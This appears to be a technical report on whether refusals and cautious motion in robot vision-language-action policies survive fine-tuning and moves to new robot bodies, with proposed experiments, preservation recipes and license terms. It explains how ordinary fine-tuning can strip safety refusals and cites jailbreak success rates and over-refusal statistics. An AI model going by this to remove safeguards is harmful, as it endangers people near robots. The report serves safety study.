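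New tasks seldom directly contradict old skills. Learning to fold a towel doesn't teach a robot a new meaning for "stack the cups". But recordings of packing sealed bleach work against a refusal to pack a leaking bottle. Refusals may therefore fade faster than skills when the new data resembles the hazardous situations, and perhaps more slowly when it doesn't.

A refusal can also be thought of as a mask over a skill the robot still has. In *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) suppressed individual skills in a policy by subtracting the weight changes that came from learning them. For five of ten skills, the robot then failed in all 20 runs from new starting positions. In a relearning test on one skill, the results were consistent with a mask that training could quickly remove, rather than a deletion. Fine-tuning a robot to pack sealed bleach could likewise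 remove a bleach refusal, because it trains the skill that the refusal would mask. The study is weak evidence about refusals, however, because none of the safety teams trained theirs by subtraction.

SafeVLA and ShieldVLA train caution as a way of moving that applies to every task. Ordinary fine-tuning replaces reinforcement learning with behavior cloning, which removes the penalty for safety violations from the loss. The policy then learns to imitate the operator's movements, which could reinforce the caution or undo it.

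A lost refusal is also harder to notice than a forgotten skill. The robot visibly fails when a customer asks for a skill it has forgotten, but the customer sees no sign of a lost refusal until a hazard appears and the robot acts, as its latest training taught it to, instead of refusing.

A refusal trained with today's methods would probably weaken substantially if the integrator's data included harmless tasks close to the hazards. With unrelated data, the outcome is much harder to predict, because the skill studies suggest the refusal would be lost, while the evidence from the planted behavior suggests it would survive.

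### The missing experiment

The refusal-augmented π0 is the best policy to start from because Chen and colleagues also trained a version on the same safe tasks without refusals. In the physical socket test, for example, both versions completed 33% of safe insertions, but the hazardous rate was 25% without refusals and 1% with them.

A team would fine-tune copies of both versions on about 300 new recordings, as in the table.

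| Starting policy | Further training | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to decline | None | Gives the starting level |
| Trained to decline | More of the original data, refusals included | Shows the effect of extra updates alone |
| Trained to decline | Harmless tasks unlike the hazards | Tests ordinary fine-tuning |
| Trained to decline | Harmless tasks close to the hazards | Tests data that contradicts the refusals |
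| Trained to decline | The same close tasks plus some refusals | Shows whether replay prevents a loss |
| Never trained to decline | Harmless tasks close to the hazards | Shows the level with no safety behavior |

The team should run each kind of further training with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, at least three times each, because Jang and colleagues' GR00T policies behaved differently from one training run to the next. It should then repeat the comparison with a SAFI policy, which holds still instead of returning home, and with ShieldVLA's version of OpenVLA-OFT, which has learned to avoid collisions.

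The main measurement would be the ratio $R$ of hazardous to safe completions in paired scenes. The share of the safety behavior that fine-tuning removed is then

$$\text{share lost}=\frac{R_{\text{after}}-R_{\text{before}}}{R_{\text{never}}-R_{\text{before}}}$$

where $R_{\text{never}}$ comes from the policy that never learned to decline, after the same fine-tuning. With the ratios from Chen and colleagues' physical tests, 0.01 and 0.86, a fine-tuned policy with a ratio of 0.43 would have lost about half of its safety behavior.

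The experiment would need a manageable number of runs. At Chen and colleagues' completion rates, a policy with intact refusals would complete about 1 of 200 hazardous runs, a policy that had lost a tenth of its safety behavior would complete about 9, and a policy that had lost all of it would complete about 80. Small losses would be harder to detect if results varied much between training runs.

Counting completed tasks is not enough, though. Some runs should begin partway through the hazardous task, because several policies that Zheyuan Liu and colleagues had trained not to turn on a stove still did so every time they took over midway. The tests should also include hazards absent from the refusal training, since a policy might keep its safe response only for familiar ones. For policies that should hold still, the tests can use Jang and colleagues' standard, which counts the arm as not having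 started if it completes nothing, touches nothing and moves less than 5 centimeters. Policies that return the arm home should instead be scored using HazardArena's attempt and commit stages.

For a policy trained to avoid collisions, the team should count violations only among runs in which the robot engages with the task. *MANIGUARD* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on safety-annotated data raised π0's overall violation rate from 16.7% to 23.8%, although the rate among engaged runs fell. Before fine-tuning, many runs were safe only because the robot did little. Afterward, it engaged with its tasks about twice as often, so it had more opportunities to do harm.

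If $R$ rises toward the never-trained level after both kinds of harmless data but stays low when the team continues training on the original mix, the language-model finding carries over to robots. Integrators should then assume that any fine-tuning can remove refusals. If $R$ rises only after training on tasks close to the hazards, the danger depends on what the recordings contain.

If $R$ stays near 0.01 in every condition, the refusals survived fine-tuning, at least for this policy and this amount of training. This conclusion is valid only if the robot learned its new job and can still complete the safe twins.

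A first test could run entirely in simulation. Zhang and colleagues have released SafeVLA's models, data and test scenes, and the code for SAFI is also public. So another team could fine-tune a safety-trained policy on new tasks without first inventing a training method.

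## Moving a policy to a different robot body

A safety behavior that survives fine-tuning can still fail on a new robot, because the arm, gripper and controller determine what the policy's outputs make the robot do. The packing firm would face this problem if it switched to a longer, faster arm.

### From the policy's output to centimeters

OpenVLA outputs a number between −1 and 1 for each dimension of movement. The release includes a file, *modeling_prismatic.py*, that converts this output $\hat a$ into a robot command $a$:

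$$a = 0.5\,(\hat a + 1)(q_{99}-q_{01}) + q_{01}$$

Here $q_{01}$ and $q_{99}$ are the 1st and 99th percentiles of the recorded actions in a dataset that the user selects. Suppose these were −2 and 2 cm per step on the firm's old arm and −5 and 5 cm on the new one. An output of 0.4 then gives

$$0.5\times1.4\times4-2=0.8\ \text{cm}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.5\times1.4\times10-5=2\ \text{cm}$$

At 10 steps a second, the speed rises from 8 to 20 cm/s. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so an arm of the same mass would hit a hand with about six times the energy.

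Fine-tuning corrects this only for movements in the new data. The policy learns from the firm's 300 recordings which outputs produce ordinary packing movements on the new arm. If the policy had also learned to output small numbers near people, and nobody comes near the arm in the recordings, it does not learn that those numbers now produce larger movements.

A policy trained to hold still can also fail on a new arm. On the old arm, an output of 0 means no movement. If the new arm's recorded range is lopsided, say −1 to 3 cm, the same output moves the arm 1 cm per step, the midpoint of that range. At 10 steps per second, the arm would drift at 10 cm/s.

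The formula keeps each rescaled movement within the recorded range. But that range reflects how the operators moved, and faster operators would widen it, so it isn't a safety limit. The code also accepts any dataset on the model's list, even one that doesn't match the robot.

*Same Weights, Different Robot* (Tai, 2026) tested what happens when somebody selects the wrong dataset's action ranges. Tai converted recorded LIBERO demonstrations into normalized actions, converted them back using the ranges of a related dataset, and replayed them on the same simulated arm. Successes fell from 28 of 28 to 2 of 28 in one group of tasks, and from 26 of 26 to none in another. Shifting the ranges only a quarter of the way toward the wrong ones cut successes in the first group to 17. The replays had no policy using camera images to correct errors, so a real policy might do better. Tai counted only successes,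 not collisions.

An integrator can calculate the change before the robot moves. With $z=0.5(\hat a+1)$, Tai's formula for the difference between the two commands is

$$\Delta=\big(q_{01}^{\text{new}}-q_{01}^{\text{old}}\big)+z\Big[\big(q_{99}^{\text{new}}-q_{01}^{\text{new}}\big)-\big(q_{99}^{\text{old}}-q_{01}^{\text{old}}\big)\Big]$$

In the example, $z$ is 0.7 and the difference is $-3+0.7\times6=1.2$ cm. *FAN* (2026) points out that changing the ranges changes what a policy's prediction physically means, so keeping the old ranges would avoid the problem. With the old ranges, the new arm couldn't take larger steps than the old one, which might be acceptable at a packing station.

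### Reach, strength, cameras and timing

Many policies specify only where the gripper should go and leave the joints to the controller. On an arm with different proportions, the same gripper path can swing the elbow into something. *EmbodiSteer* (2026) trained one policy per task on recordings from a handheld gripper and used it on a UR5 and a Franka arm. The policy did not account for the arm's shape, so the arm's body collided with obstacles. In the real-world tests, the robot could knock an obstacle aside and still finish the task, so the success rate alone would have missed the collision.

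A shorter reach can make a policy look safer than it is. In *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026), one policy had similar success rates on several arms but did worst on the UR3e, which has a particularly short forward reach. A robot that can't reach the baby can't hand it a knife or a toy, so the ratio of hazardous to safe completions is a better measure than the hazardous rate here too.

A policy's performance also depends on the strength of the new body. *Embodiment-Classifier Guidance* (2026) reports that π0, with its weights unchanged, succeeded in 70 of 80 runs on a simulated KUKA arm with a full-strength wrist and in 29 of 80 when the wrist had a quarter of that strength. A weak wrist might also fail to pull back from a hazard in time, which success rates don't measure.

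Moving the camera can hide a hazard, since a leak that was visible from above may not be visible from the side. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) describes tests in which policies that did very well on LIBERO got substantially worse when conditions such as camera viewpoint changed. The controller's timing also affects how fast the arm moves. If the new controller takes 20 steps a second instead of 10, the arm in the example moves at 40 cm/s.

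Integrators seldom move a policy to a new body without also fine-tuning it. *LAP* (2026) reports tests in which OpenVLA, MolmoAct and the base version of π0.5 produced no meaningful motion on unfamiliar robots. *Toward Embodiment Equivariant Vision-Language-Action Policy* (2025) reports that several kinds of policy failed completely after a move from a UR5 to a Fanuc arm with a shifted base, though some recovered after a few demonstrations. If a refusal disappeared after a move that included fine-tuning, a tester couldn't tell whether the new body or the fine-tuning was responsible.

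### The same weights with altered controls

In *Right Goal, Wrong Body*, Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) avoided this problem by keeping the weights fixed. They also kept the same simulated arm and cameras, and changed only how the arm responded to commands. They delayed the commands, tripled the controller's gain (how strongly the arm responds), rotated the directions of movement, or combined several changes. They counted a run as unsafe if the robot touched something other than its target, displaced or dropped an object, or moved too fast.

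The table shows results for π0.5 on eight LIBERO tasks. Each cell gives the success rate followed by the share of unsafe runs. Linear calibration corrects the commands with a fixed formula, and ReGround is the team's method.

| Change | No correction | Linear calibration | ReGround |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 ms delay | 61% / 68% | 49% / 100% | 96% / 29% |
| 400 ms delay | 16% / 86% | 7% / 100% | 90% / 35% |
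| Triple gain | 15% / 100% | 94% / 100% | 96% / 77% |
| Directions rotated by 90° | 0% / 80% | 98% / 76% | 98% / 29% |
| Combined change | 0% / 78% | 86% / 23% | 97% / 17% |

With triple gain, linear calibration restored success to 94%, but every run was still unsafe. An integrator who adjusted the new robot only until it completed its tasks could also end up with a robot that succeeds but behaves unsafely.

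It is hard to say how much the changes added to the danger, because the unchanged robot was unsafe in 9% of runs in the team's validation tests but about 40% in the final tests, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. With ReGround, π0.5 was safer under four of the five changes than it was on the unchanged robot in the final tests. The uncorrected rates of 68% to 100% are still well above either baseline.

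ReGround first predicts the path that the policy's commands would have produced on the original robot. It then uses a model learned from random movements to find commands that produce roughly the same path on the altered robot. For the 250 ms delay, 50 seconds of random movement was enough for a 98% success rate. The method should also preserve a trained habit of slowing down or holding still, because it reproduces the intended motion and does not change the weights. On a longer arm, however, reproducing the original gripper path could put the elbow where a person is standing.

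### Collisions and force on unfamiliar robots

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *CrossSafe*, come closest to measuring learned safety before and after a change of body. They studied a safety filter, a separate network that checks each proposed action and replaces it if a collision looks unavoidable. The filter estimates

$$V(s)=\sup_{\pi}\inf_{t\ge0}h(s_t)$$

where $h$ is the distance between the robot and the obstacle, with negative values meaning overlap. $V(s)$ is the closest the robot will come to the obstacle if it does its best to avoid it from state $s$ onward. If the estimate for a proposed action is negative, the filter substitutes a safer one.

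The team trained five filters, each on a different two-armed robot in simulation, and tested each filter on all five robots. The planner had no information about a drink carton that stood in the robot's path.

| Condition | Runs with a collision | Average contact force |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64.1% | 180 N |
| Filter on the robot it was trained on | 37.6% | 113 N |
| Filter on other robots | 54.4% | 145 N |

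A filter prevented collisions in 26.5% of runs on its own robot and 9.7% on others, so just over a third of the protection carried over. This fraction is rough because results on the filters' own robots varied widely. Filters trained on four robots did better on the fifth, with collisions in 49.8% of runs. But on a robot called Piper, such a filter slightly raised the collision rate, from 51.6% to 56.0%. When Piper was among the training robots, the rate was 29.3%.

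Tabbara and colleagues also built a filter on the image encoder of X-VLA, an actual VLA. The filter received the positions of the grippers but not of the rest of the arms. On unfamiliar robots, it reduced collisions only to 53.8%, and average contact force rose to 247 N, though this figure varied enormously between filters. A policy that receives only its gripper's position probably has similar trouble keeping the rest of an unfamiliar arm from hitting things.

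These filters are not VLAs, and the experiment involved no refusals. The networks received information about each robot's joints and proportions, which OpenVLA does not. Collision avoidance that a VLA has learned, as in SafeVLA, may therefore transfer even less well.

A new body can also make violations harder to detect. *SafeVLA-Bench* limits some kinds of contact to 200 N, but an arm without force sensing can't measure whether it has stayed below that limit.

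### What Google DeepMind tests

One way to handle a change of body is to tell the model what the new robot can't do. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* with part of the ASIMOV-2.0 benchmark. Each of 164 items pairs a generated image with a written limit. For example, one robot can lift 10 kg per arm, must use both arms for anything between 10 and 20 kg, and can't lift more. The model has to point to the objects that the robot can handle, and fails if it points to any that the robot can't.

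The largest group, 37 items, concerns the gripper. Others cover materials, heat, reach and the use of several arms. Leading models from September 2025 broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Newer models have probably improved, and Parada describes Gemini Robotics ER 2 as the company's best so far at following safety constraints.

Test items on gripper limits were about as hard as the rest, though Jindal and colleagues say that models made the most errors on them and may know too little about hardware. These items made up 23% of the test and accounted for 26% of Claude Opus 4.1's violations and 20% of GPT-5's.

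The team then trained a Gemini Robotics reasoning model on 200 similar examples, and it broke fewer limits than any of the other models. This approach suits integrators because the limit is written as text, so a firm that buys an arm with half the payload can change one sentence without changing the weights. However, the benchmark only tests pointing at pictures, and the integrator needs a planner that can use the sentence. Nothing suggests that OpenVLA would stay within a payload limit added to its instruction.

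Google DeepMind tested how Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 moves mostly on standing two-armed tasks. The model card gives no collision rates for any robot and excludes the risks of mobile robots and whole-body control. The tests therefore can't establish how safely the model moves on the drastically different bodies that Parada says it can adapt to within hours.

### Which behavior should carry over

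Refusing to hand a knife to a baby is an example of what *Gemini Robotics* (2025) calls semantic safety. The decision depends on the knife and the baby, so it should be the same on every robot arm. But a safe speed or grip depends on the robot, so the integrator has to retrain the policy for the new robot or enforce the limits in the controller.

Many behaviors combine the two, because even a correct refusal has to end in some movement.

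| Behavior | What a new body can change | What the integrator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Declining to hand a knife to a baby | The camera's view and the form of the output | Repeat the test with harmless twin tasks |
| Holding still | The output that means "no movement" | Check the rescaling formula at that output |
| Returning to a home position | The path of the elbow and forearm | Record new demonstrations or use a motion planner |
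| Moving slowly near people | The size and rate of each step | Set a speed limit in the controller |
| Gripping gently | The gripper's strength | Set a force limit in the gripper's controller |
| Leaving heavy objects alone | The payload | Give the planner the new limit |

For physical safety, Google's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* (2025) recommends controllers built for the specific hardware. Their speed and force limits have to suit the new robot and meet the relevant safety standards.

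The semantic part may not transfer automatically either. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) rewrote the ASIMOV-2.0 items as harmful requests, such as asking which object would roll off a conveyor belt and hit someone. Five models refused an average of 43.8% of these requests when they could answer in text, but only 12.7% when they had to mark the object in the image. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 3% of the marking requests after safety training on text refusals alone, and 71% after training on refusals in the marking format.

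Moving a policy from one arm to another is a smaller change than moving from text to coordinates, especially if both arms use the same kind of command. But if the integrator also replaces the action head, for instance to output joint angles instead of gripper movements, a refusal learned through the old head may not carry over to the new one.

Nobody seems to have published a test of a VLA's refusals before and after moving it to a different robot body. A team could run one by applying Siddique and colleagues' changes to the refusal-augmented π0 with its weights fixed, then replacing the simulated arm. The test should start with mild changes or correct the commands with ReGround, because a policy that can't complete ordinary tasks would appear to refuse everything. π0.5 completed none of its ordinary tasks after an uncorrected 90° rotation.

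## Fine-tuning recipes that may preserve safety behavior

The packing firm has some choice in how it fine-tunes, and several published recipes aim to preserve what a model learned earlier. Nobody seems to have tested whether, with any of these recipes, a safety-trained robot policy still refuses hazardous tasks after it learns new harmless ones. The table grades each recipe by the closest available evidence.

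| Recipe | Closest evidence | What the integrator needs besides its own recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Mix refusals into the task data | Safety in robot policies, but only for teaching refusals | Examples of declining, which it can make itself |
| Match the original model's outputs on hazardous inputs | Language models only | The original weights and some hazardous inputs |
| Limit safety violations during training | Safety in robot policies, but only for teaching caution | A simulator that detects violations |
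| Write actions as text and train with LoRA | General knowledge in robot policies | A vision-language model that still answers in text |
| Shield the backbone from the action expert | Command-following in robot policies | Training code and image-and-text data |
| Average the old and new weights | Skills in robot policies | The original weights |
| Repair refusals afterward | Language models only | An original model that refuses |

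### Mixing refusals into the task data

Refusal-augmented fine-tuning has the best evidence for safety in a robot policy. Chen and colleagues used it to train π0 to turn back from hazards, with no visible loss of ordinary skill.

Demonstrations of robots declining tasks are scarce. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* that most teams collect and release only successful expert demonstrations, and that recording dangerous situations may endanger people and robots. Generating refusals in simulation, as HazardArena does, avoids that danger.

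Language-model developers rarely publish their safety data either. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, have the model generate a substitute. They tell it that it once refused a request on some topic, such as theft or weapons, and ask it to repeat the request. They also write the first words of its reply so that it continues with a plausible harmful request. They do this 512 times for each of 38 topics and remove near-duplicates and irrelevant requests. The model then answers the remaining requests normally. A separate guard model flags unsafe answers, and the original model replaces those with refusals. The resulting data makes up 10% of the fine-tuning examples and takes about 13 minutes to produce on one data-center GPU.

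The table shows the share of harmful answers, averaged over five fine-tuning tasks. BeaverTails and Aegis are public safety datasets, which the team also mixed in at 10%.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Task data only | With BeaverTails | With Aegis | With GR-SAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 | 0.6% | 1.0% | 14.0% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3 | 3.7% | 6.3% | 31.6% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | 12.4% | 16.4% | 42.2% | 11.8% | 10.7% |
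| Mistral | 37.3% | 45.5% | 43.4% | 12.8% | 13.7% |

Adding BeaverTails to the task data made three of the four models far more harmful than the task data alone did. Fang and colleagues attribute this to low-quality examples. An integrator therefore can't assume that a dataset described as safety data will help. OLMo2 is the only one of the four models whose developers published the original safety data. Mixing in that data gave 0.6%, so the generated data was about as good.

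The word "replay" in the method's full name is a little misleading, at least for Llama 3. When the team kept that model's own answers unchanged, its rate of harmful answers stayed at about 6%. Nearly all of the improvement came from replacing unsafe answers with refusals, which amounts to new safety training. The same guard model selected the answers to replace and scored the finished models, so the scores may somewhat overstate how safe those models are.

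Task accuracy usually changed by less than one percentage point, but Mistral's fell from 82% to 73% on a test of what pronouns refer to. Raising the share of safety data from 10% to 30% increased Llama 3's rate of harmful answers to one set of jailbreak prompts from 0.9% to 8.1%.

An integrator can't apply this method directly to π0, which can't write out hazardous requests. In the robot equivalent, the integrator would have to think of hazardous scenes, run the downloaded policy in them, and record it when it declines. Where the policy goes ahead, the integrator would record an operator declining instead.

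General safety examples may also fail to cover the relevant hazard. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes a problem similar to that of sealed and leaking bleach, where behavior that is right in one setting is wrong in another. Training on acceptable examples from a research setting made four language models behave worse in a privacy-sensitive one. Adding general safety examples did not reliably help, even when they outnumbered the task examples four to one.

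*DataRx* (2026) also reports highly inconsistent results from mixing in publicly available safety data at random. Examples that a model initially answered unsafely worked better than those it already refused, which fits the Llama 3 result. The packing firm should therefore focus on the hazards its policy currently gets wrong, such as a bottle with a barely visible leak.

### Matching the original model's outputs

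*Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports that training on too many safety examples led language models to reject harmless queries. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, measured this effect and tested an alternative to adding more refusal data, in which the fine-tuned model has to keep producing the original model's outputs on a fixed set of inputs.

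They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B with LoRA on three tasks in a row: writing code, summarizing German text and answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples, to which they added the same 500 safety examples. Of these, 350 paired a harmful request with a refusal, and 150 paired a harmless but suspicious-looking request with a helpful answer. Their loss has three terms, written here with simpler symbols:

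$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \beta\, L_{\text{examples}} + \gamma\, L_{\text{match}}$$

$L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary loss on the new task. $L_{\text{examples}}$ is low when the model assigns high probability to the written responses in the safety examples. $L_{\text{match}}$ is the average squared difference between the word scores of the model being trained and those of the original model on the same safety examples. Setting $\beta$ or $\gamma$ to 0 removes the corresponding term, and the experiments used only the values 0 and 1.

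The table shows results after all three tasks, averaged over three task orders. The harmless requests come from XSTest, a set of prompts that resemble unsafe ones.

| Training | Mistral, harmful answered | Mistral, harmless refused | Llama, harmful answered | Llama, harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1% | 4.8% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Task data only | 69.6% | 2.8% | 38.3% | 3.5% |
| With safety examples | 1.0% | 28.0% | 1.2% | 24.9% |
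| With matching | 46.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| With both | 7.1% | 17.3% | 1.4% | 10.5% |

Only matching preserved the models' original behavior. It kept Llama close to its original results on both measures, but it also left Mistral answering almost half of the harmful requests, because the original Mistral had done so. Training on the safety examples made both models much safer than the originals, but also much more likely to refuse harmless requests. On a harder set of harmless requests, Mistral's refusal rate rose from 13% to 66%.

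Scores on the three new tasks were similar under every method, so a developer who tracked only those would not have noticed the extra refusals. In two Mistral runs that used both terms, raising the share of harmless requests from 30% to 50% helped somewhat, lowering refusals on the harder set by 11 to 15 points but raising harmful answers by 1 to 6 points.

Matching the original policy's outputs could suit an integrator well, since the integrator already has the downloaded weights and can compute the target outputs once in advance. In a robot version, the firm would collect camera images of hazardous scenes and train the new policy to produce the same movements there as the original. It would not need demonstrations of refusals, but it would need images from every stage of a refusal, including the arm's return. Training could match action-token scores for OpenVLA and predicted movements for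 π0. This approach remains untested in robots, and with today's OpenVLA or π0 it would mostly preserve the tendency to proceed in hazardous scenes.

An integrator can also limit safety violations directly while the policy learns its new task. SafeVLA and ShieldVLA do this, and task success generally improves too. But the integrator would have to replace simple behavior cloning with reinforcement learning in a simulator that contains many hazards and detects each kind of violation, which is a large undertaking for a firm with 300 recordings.

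### Limiting the change to the backbone

A developer can try to change the backbone less during fine-tuning instead of adding safety data. Hancock and colleagues argue that robot training damages a backbone because action data looks nothing like the text and images the backbone was trained on. They therefore turn the actions into text.

Gemini, a commercial model, divided each recorded demonstration into short steps. It labeled every step with a subtask ("move to object"), a rough direction ("down and slightly forward") and the movement as written numbers. The team then fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B-IT, an instruct-tuned vision-language model, on this text using only LoRA. To control the arm, the fine-tuned model writes the subtask, the direction and the numbers in turn, and Gemini checks whether each subtask is finished.

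In more than 800 trials on a real robot arm, the resulting policy did nearly as well as OpenVLA, the best performer, on simple tasks, and better than OpenVLA on tasks that needed outside knowledge, such as following instructions in Hindi. It also kept over 85% of Gemma's performance on twelve tests of question answering about images, while OpenVLA scored zero on ten of them. Guessing on multiple-choice questions would score above zero, so OpenVLA had probably stopped giving usable answers in words, regardless of what knowledge it retained.

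LoRA seems to account for most of the retention. A second version, also trained with LoRA but with arbitrary tokens standing for the digits in each movement, did almost as well on the image questions. But when the robot had to pick up the item above a picture of a cartoon character, that version succeeded in 30% of trials, compared with 60% for the version that wrote ordinary numbers. A model can therefore retain knowledge after training even though that knowledge has less effect on how the arm moves.

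An inherited refusal is more likely to survive under this recipe than under the others, because the backbone has had instruct tuning and the policy can still answer in words. Hancock and colleagues measured knowledge and task success, but not refusals. One cycle of action generation took a median of 6.1 seconds, far too slow to react to a hand in the box. The policy can't rotate the gripper, and the team trained it for only one type of robot. An integrator can't use the recipe to protect an existing policy like OpenVLA, because training has to start again from a vision-language model.

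The method of Driess and colleagues is more practical for fast robots. It blocks the action expert's error signals in the attention layers so that they don't reach the backbone, which learns from action tokens and image-and-text data instead. Training both kinds of action output takes about 20% more computation, but in one table-clearing test π0 needed 7.5 times as many updates to reach similar performance, so the method saves time overall.

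The recipe improved command-following and usually task success, but on LIBERO-10, a set of longer simulated tasks, it scored 85.8% against 94.5% for OpenVLA-OFT. The image-and-text data also helped, especially with instructions about unfamiliar objects. A developer could easily add written refusals to that data, but whether they would affect the arm's actions is unknown.

An integrator would have to keep the protection on during its own fine-tuning. Blocking the error signals makes sense only if the backbone also learns to predict actions as tokens, but Physical Intelligence's public code for π0.5 supports only the continuous output, so the integrator would have to write the token prediction itself. Driess and colleagues also concede that their policies still sometimes ignore instructions, probably because of correlations in the training data.

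### Averaging the old and new weights

Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, propose a much simpler method, which they call RETAIN. The integrator fine-tunes a copy of the policy as usual and then averages its weights with the original ones:

$$\tilde\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{pre}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{ft}}$$

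Here $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ are the downloaded weights, $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ the fine-tuned weights, and $\alpha$ a number between 0 and 1. At $\alpha=0$ the robot runs the original policy and at $\alpha=1$ the fine-tuned one. An integrator that used LoRA can simply multiply the added term by $\alpha$, because

$$\theta_{\text{pre}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{ft}}-\theta_{\text{pre}}) = \theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_B\theta_A$$

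Averaging needs no further training and doesn't slow the robot down. The integrator only has to try a few values of $\alpha$. On real robots, Yadav and colleagues tried 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 in one unfamiliar scene and used the best value in the other scenes.

Researchers taught a version of π0 to wipe a whiteboard and to put plates in a rack, with roughly 50 and 100 demonstrations. Ordinary fine-tuning methods succeeded 70% to 80% of the time in familiar conditions but only 30% to 50% in new ones, with different objects, backgrounds or camera positions. In new conditions, the averaged policies succeeded in more than 60% of runs with plates and close to 80% with the whiteboard. They did about as well as the original policy on 44 other real-world tasks.

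Including some of the original training data in the fine-tuning data improved results further, but an integrator has that data only if the developer published it. In simulation, averaging only the language backbone and leaving the other parts fully fine-tuned worked about as well as averaging everything. The known failure is choosing too small an $\alpha$, which leaves the policy so close to the original that it can barely do the new task.

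In theory, averaging may also protect refusals. If safety training has brought the safety loss to a minimum, as Springer and colleagues assume, the loss rises with the square of the distance the weights move. Averaging with $\alpha=0.5$ halves that distance, so it should cut the rise to about a quarter. With $\alpha=0.8$, about 64% of the rise would remain. This approximation holds only for small changes in the weights, and even a small rise in loss can change a decision.

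Better performance in new conditions could also reduce safety. Yadav and colleagues want the new skill to carry over to objects that were not in the recordings, and a leaking bottle is such an object. An averaged policy might retain more of its refusal behavior but also be better at packing the leaking bottle. A firm that uses this method should choose $\alpha$ by testing hazardous scenes and matching harmless ones, because packing success alone would favor the value that packs the most bottles, including leaking ones.

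### Repairing refusals after fine-tuning

If a model has already lost its refusals, an integrator may be able to restore them without training it again. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, propose such a method, SPECTRA. It starts from the original model's refusal direction, the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. The integrator then runs harmful prompts through the fine-tuned model to find which part of a layer's output they use most, and changes that layer's weights $W$ to

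$$W' = W + c\, r\, r^{\top}\Pi W$$

The vector $r$ is the refusal direction, $\Pi$ keeps only the part of the output that harmful prompts use, and $c$ sets the strength of the repair. If a prompt's output in that part already points somewhat toward refusal, the new weights push it further. Harmless prompts should produce little output in that part, so the change should hardly affect them.

Chhabra and colleagues repaired five models that other developers had fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance. The clearest success was a finance version of Gemma 2, whose rate of harmful answers to finance-related requests fell from 72% to 7%. The rate for a medical version of Llama 2 fell from 29% to 12%. The rate for the finance version of Llama 2 barely changed, from 8.5% to 7.1%, and one type of jailbreak still worked on that model 47% of the time, down from 62%.

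Performance in each model's own field changed by at most about 3 points. The finance version of Gemma 2 lost 5 points on a general reading test. False refusals rose by at most 1.3 points, but that figure comes from 1,000 ordinary instructions. The harmless but suspicious-looking requests that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used are a harder test. A different repair, SafeLoRA, adjusts the weight changes from fine-tuning using versions of the original model from before and after its safety training. It lowered Llama's harmful answers from 38% to 20% but raised refusals of those harmless requests from 11% to 44%. At the same setting, it did not help Mistral.

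Both repairs work only if the developer released a model with safety training. SPECTRA also needs a suitable strength and layer for each model. An integrator could try SPECTRA today on a planner that answers in text. Srivastava and Aqlan changed OpenVLA's task by altering its activations, which suggests that something similar is possible in a VLA. However, a policy that never learned to decline would have no refusal direction to restore.

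### What an integrator can use today

Without the original safety data, the packing firm's best option is refusal-augmented fine-tuning with examples it makes itself. This is the only one of these recipes that has trained a robot policy to refuse hazardous instructions without making it worse at its ordinary tasks. It also suits OpenVLA, π0 and MolmoAct2, which probably have no safety behavior to preserve.

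The firm could record an operator setting aside a bleach bottle that leaks colored water, so the leak looks hazardous but isn't. It should pair each such recording with one of an intact bottle going into the box, using the same instruction and lighting. Otherwise the policy may learn to decline all bleach, and if the robot stops for every intact bottle, somebody will soon remove its refusals.

The number of refusals the firm needs is uncertain. Chen and colleagues used as many refusals as ordinary demonstrations. A 10% share worked in GR-SAP, which would be about 33 refusals alongside 300 packing demonstrations, but no robot experiment shows that so few are enough. Retraining may also easily overwrite a single stock response, such as always returning home, so the firm should include the refusals again every time it retrains the policy.

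If the downloaded policy already declines to act in some hazardous scenes, the firm can add the matching term for those scenes. Averaging the downloaded and fine-tuned weights afterward takes almost no work to try, and the firm can discard the result if it packs more leaking bottles than the fine-tuned policy.

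## License terms and restricted access

The packing firm can decide whether to add refusals to its training data. A developer could take that decision away by making safety behavior a condition of the model's license, or by giving the model only to customers it can supervise. The licenses of the main open robot models require almost nothing of this kind. One NVIDIA license had a clause that came close to such a condition, but the company's newer terms omit it.

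### Which terms apply

Several licenses can cover one VLA, because different organizations may own its code, its weights and its backbone. All of OpenVLA's checkpoints carry the MIT license, which lets anyone use and change them if they keep the license text and the copyright notice. But the weights are derived from Llama 2, and Meta's Llama 2 license also applies to them, according to OpenVLA's code repository. Meta bans certain uses, including activities that risk death or injury, such as operating heavy machinery. A small arm that packs detergent probably doesn't count as heavy machinery, but an integrator with a larger robot shouldn't rely on the MIT license alone.

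π0 has the same two layers. Physical Intelligence distributes its repository with both the Apache 2.0 license and Google's Gemma terms, and *pi0-base PyTorch checkpoint*, an unofficial conversion of the weights, includes copies of both. Apache 2.0 is about as permissive as MIT. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, last changed in April 2026, are stricter. Anyone who passes on a model derived from Gemma must write Google's use restrictions into the contract with the recipient. If the packing firm sold a robot with a fine-tuned π0 on board, its customer would have to accept them.

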